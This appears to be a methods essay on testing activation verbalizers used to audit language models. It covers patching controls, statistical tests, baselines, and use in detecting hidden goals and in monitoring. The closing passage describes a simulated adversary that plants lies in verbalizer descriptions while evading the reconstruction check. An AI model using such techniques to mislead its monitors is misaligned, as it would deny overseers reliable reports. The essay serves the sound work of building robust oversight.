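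Before comparing a description with a copy edited to make one claim false, researchers need to check that the edit changed the meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment in which a language model judged that only 48% of such edits had done so. Some replaced a word with a synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages". With a question-answering verbalizer, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the true and false versions. With an autoencoder, they can compare reconstruction scores, but these measure what the reconstructor responds to rather than what the verbalizer read.

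### How counterfactual patching works

Suppose the target model reads one of two messages:

- "The parcel goes to Lyon. The driver leaves at noon."
- "The parcel goes to Porto. The driver leaves at noon."

A researcher wants to know whether a verbalizer can read the destination from the activation at "noon", where the tokens are the same. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write many pairs of messages that differ in one fact. Use each message as the recipient in one test and the donor in another.
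2. Run the target model on both messages, check that it can state the destination, and record its activations at the same layer and token.
3. Give the verbalizer the recipient's activation and ask a neutral question, such as "Where is the parcel going?"
4. Replace the activation with the donor's and ask exactly the same question, with the same settings.
5. Have a judge who doesn't know which message was the donor sort the answers. With Lyon as the recipient, "Porto" follows the donor, "Lyon" stays with the recipient, and anything else does neither.

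If the verbalizer receives only one activation, the swap removes all the information it had about the recipient, so an answer of "Lyon" would come from its prior. If it receives several activations and the researcher swaps only some of them, "Lyon" may instead come from the ones left in place. Researchers should therefore report how many activations they swapped and at which positions.

The researcher can also make the swap inside the target model by inserting the donor's activation at an early layer, letting the model continue, and giving the verbalizer an activation from a later layer. This also shows whether the target's own answer changes from Lyon to Porto. If the description changes but the answer does not, the verbalizer may have read a fact that the target stored but did not use.

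Any swap can disrupt a model, so the results need to be compared with those of placebo swaps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) patched individual steps in a model's reasoning and sorted the final answers in the same three ways. With each patch, it also swapped activations at a random position outside the reasoning steps. Another control inserted entities from unrelated problems, which should rarely appear in the answer.

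*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) swapped activations between questions on which a model was confident and questions on which it was not. It also swapped them between two confident cases and between two unconfident ones, to measure the disruption that any foreign activation causes. It matched donors and recipients on question and answer length.

In an invented example with the parcels, 100 swaps produce 52 answers that follow the donor, 30 that stay with the recipient and 18 that do neither. In 100 placebo swaps between different messages about Lyon, 15 answers no longer name Lyon, so the swapping itself could explain most of the 18. If the verbalizer also names Porto in four of 100 cases where neither message mentions it, the 52 answers that follow the donor are far more than its general tendency to name Porto would produce.

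Even a perfect result would not rule out text inversion, because a verbalizer that recovers the words "goes to Porto" from the donor's activation will follow the donor every time. Ruling it out requires the same-text control.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A verbalizer answers 200 questions about a target model, and the researcher runs three of the controls on the same questions.

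| Condition | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | 136 | 68% |
| Input-only | 122 | 61% |
| Shuffled signal | 82 | 41% |
| No signal | 80 | 40% |

The verbalizer uses its activations, since it gets 56 more answers right with them than without them. Shuffled activations add only two right answers, so a real activation from the wrong item is about as useful as none. The verbalizer and the input-only baseline are closer, and the comparison between them depends on which questions each got right.

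| | Input-only right | Input-only wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer right | 106 | 30 |
| Verbalizer wrong | 16 | 48 |

McNemar's test uses only the 46 questions on which the two disagree. If they were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 23 wins for each. Let b be the number that only the verbalizer got right and c the number that only the baseline got right. The test statistic is

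χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 16)² / 46 ≈ 4.26

which gives a p-value of about 0.039. The p-value comes from a smooth curve, whereas real counts change in whole steps. A continuity correction allows for this by subtracting one from the difference:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (14 − 1)² / 46 ≈ 3.67

The p-value is now about 0.055. An exact calculation, which treats the 46 questions as coin tosses, gives 0.054. The uncorrected p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other two are above it, so a researcher who chose the test after seeing the data could report either conclusion. With so few disagreements, it is sensible to choose the exact test in advance.

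The size of the difference is more informative than whether it crosses the threshold. The verbalizer leads by seven percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.6 points, so its advantage could be almost nothing or substantial. If the true difference were seven points and the two methods disagreed as often as they did here, a test would need about 370 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

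Pairing also matters, because many of the same questions were easy or hard in both conditions. A test that treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would ignore this and give a p-value of about 0.14.

Li and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare verbalizers with their baselines and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons here, the threshold would be about 0.017, and the verbalizer's lead over the input-only baseline would not be significant under any version of the test.

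McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions came from 20 transcripts, ten from each, a verbalizer that happened to do well on one transcript might gain several wins at once. In that case, the researcher should compute the interval by resampling whole transcripts rather than single questions.

### Why the gaps are not shares

The verbalizer's 68% shouldn't be divided into 40 points from the prior, one from having a real activation, 20 from the input text and seven from the target model's internal state, because these numbers don't measure how much each source contributed.

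One reason is that sources overlap. Suppose the verbalizer reads the answer from the activation on a share r of the questions and guesses on the rest, with the same 40% success as in the no-signal condition. Then

0.68 = r + (1 − r) × 0.40

and r is about 0.47. The verbalizer would be reading the answer on 47% of questions, although removing the activation lowers its accuracy by only 28 points. On the other 19% it would have guessed right anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses the same difficulty inside neural networks, where several pathways can each be enough to produce an output. Removing one of them may then change nothing, even though it was working.

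Another reason is that the seven-point gap is a net result. The verbalizer correctly answered 30 questions that the input-only reader missed, and missed 16 that the input-only reader got right, for a net gain of 14. Some of the 30 may reflect information from inside the target model, but others may be lucky guesses or inferences from recovered text that the input-only reader failed to make. Running the input-only reader twice with random sampling would show how many such differences chance alone produces.

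The gap also doesn't measure how useful the description would be in practice. A reader who always knew which of the two answers to trust would get 152 questions right, 30 more than the input-only reader, but trusting the verbalizer in the wrong cases could leave a reader doing worse than with the transcript alone. The input-only control should therefore also compare the same reader's score with and without the description added to the transcript.

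### Activations unlike those in training

Several of these controls create activations that the target model would not normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the center, outside the circle. They prove that swapping individual coordinates eventually leaves the natural range for almost any shape, and found that three common methods also do this in practice.

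A departure can be harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the model. It can also activate pathways the model doesn't otherwise use, which may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that whether it does harm depends on the researcher's claim. The edit needs to be natural if the claim is that the model normally works this way, but not if the claim is only that the edit changes the output.

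In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", simple distance from natural activations was worse than chance at detecting these interventions, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than successful interventions that did not use a hidden pathway.

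Their own method forces units in later layers back into the range they normally have when the model gives that answer, then checks how much the model's preference for the answer weakens. The method detected the false successes well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside that range, but poorly on the three larger models when every unit stayed within it.

The danger was greatest with methods that search for the most effective intervention, because they can find and exploit a hidden pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on detectable unusual activity. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on one task were suspect, but only when the researchers deliberately kept the search away from the most likely natural directions.

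These experiments intervene inside a model, whereas most controls for a verbalizer change its input. The lesson still applies, because a verbalizer is also a network and can respond strangely to unfamiliar vectors. A complete activation from another real text is the safest replacement, since the target model produced it. Mixing activations from two texts is riskier, and adding a steering vector or random noise is riskier still.

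Researchers can measure how far an activation has moved. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a measure called activation shift to compare a fine-tuned model with the original:

activation shift = (average squared change in the activation) / (average squared spread across neutral prompts)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the typical spread between ordinary prompts. The same measure would also work for steered or patched activations. But given Liu and Chen's results, a small shift does not prove safety. Placebo swaps with a similar shift are a better check, because they show directly how the verbalizer responds to the disturbance.

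### A reader stronger than the target model

The input-only control has a different weakness: a reader stronger than the target model may infer things from the text that the target never did. An evaluation therefore needs two input-only baselines. The first is the auditor's best reader, which shows whether the verbalizer would help an audit. The second is a copy of the target model, trained the same way as the verbalizer but given text instead of activations, which shows whether the verbalizer reads anything beyond the text. Both baselines should get as many attempts as the verbalizer and use the same answer format.

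In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call a related problem the elicitation confounder. A tool that examines a model's internals may seem to help when the researcher could have obtained the same information by questioning the model better. The team trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. Some explained their rules truthfully, some gave false explanations and some were not trained to explain themselves. Every predictor received the same ten questions and answers.

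Asking for explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were absent or false, methods that trace how each part of the input affects the output improved accuracy by three to five points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. The comparison did not include activation verbalizers, but its design would suit tests of them.

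Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's behavior beyond what the questions, answers and explanations already provide. If it adds none, the gain is zero. A gain of seven points requires at least 0.0098 nats (about 0.014 bits) per question, so a very small amount of new information could be enough.

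The limit applies to the best possible predictor. A weaker predictor can gain more, because a description can point out something the predictor missed in the text. This may have happened with Qwen in Bazzani and Mossing's tests.

### Matching the controls to the use

Running all eight controls takes time, and some require new training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The same distinction makes sense for verbalizers, provided a separate experiment tests the hypotheses.

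| Use | Controls to require |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses for a separate test | No signal, and a list of guesses from a reader of the transcript |
| Choosing which transcripts to inspect first | Those above, plus shuffled signal and an input-only reader with the same budget |
| Finding out whether a model has a hidden secret | No signal, same text with a different state, and a verbalizer that doesn't know the secret |
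| Showing what a model represented at a particular moment | All eight |
| Monitoring a model in regular use | All eight, repeated after updates to the target or the verbalizer |

Even a verbalizer used only to suggest hypotheses needs a baseline, because false leads waste time. Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could often guess the published causes of strange behavior from only a short description of it. If a verbalizer's suggestions are no better than such guesses, an auditor gains nothing by using it.

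A description needs stronger controls when people use it as evidence than when they use it as a hypothesis. An engineer who reads that a model "suspects a test" and then rewrites the test to check is using the description as a hypothesis. If a company cites the same description as evidence that its model is safe or unsafe, the description needs the controls for a claim about what the model represented. To claim that the suspicion affected the model's behavior, a researcher would also need to change the suspicion and observe the effect.

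To claim that something is absent, an auditor needs a measured rate of how often the verbalizer detects it when it is present. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verbalizer reports a hidden goal in 40% of models that have one and 5% of models that don't. An auditor who starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal should raise it to about 47% if the verbalizer reports one, but lower it only to about 6.6% if it doesn't. If the rates were measured on planted goals, both calculations depend on those goals being about as easy to detect as real ones.

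When a verbalizer is used for regular monitoring, the model may change after the verbalizer has passed its controls. Dingeto found that linear probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still in the activations and a simple realignment restored the probes. Verbalizers may be more robust, but passing a control on one version of a model is weak evidence about how they will perform on a much later one.

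A monitor may also face an adversary. Dingeto simulated one that edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty that the lies would otherwise have caused. An independent probe detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95 in a model trained to keep the relevant facts readable, compared with 0.51 in an ordinary model. Anyone who relies on a verbalizer under such conditions should therefore test it against deliberately misleading descriptions as well as ordinary mistakes.
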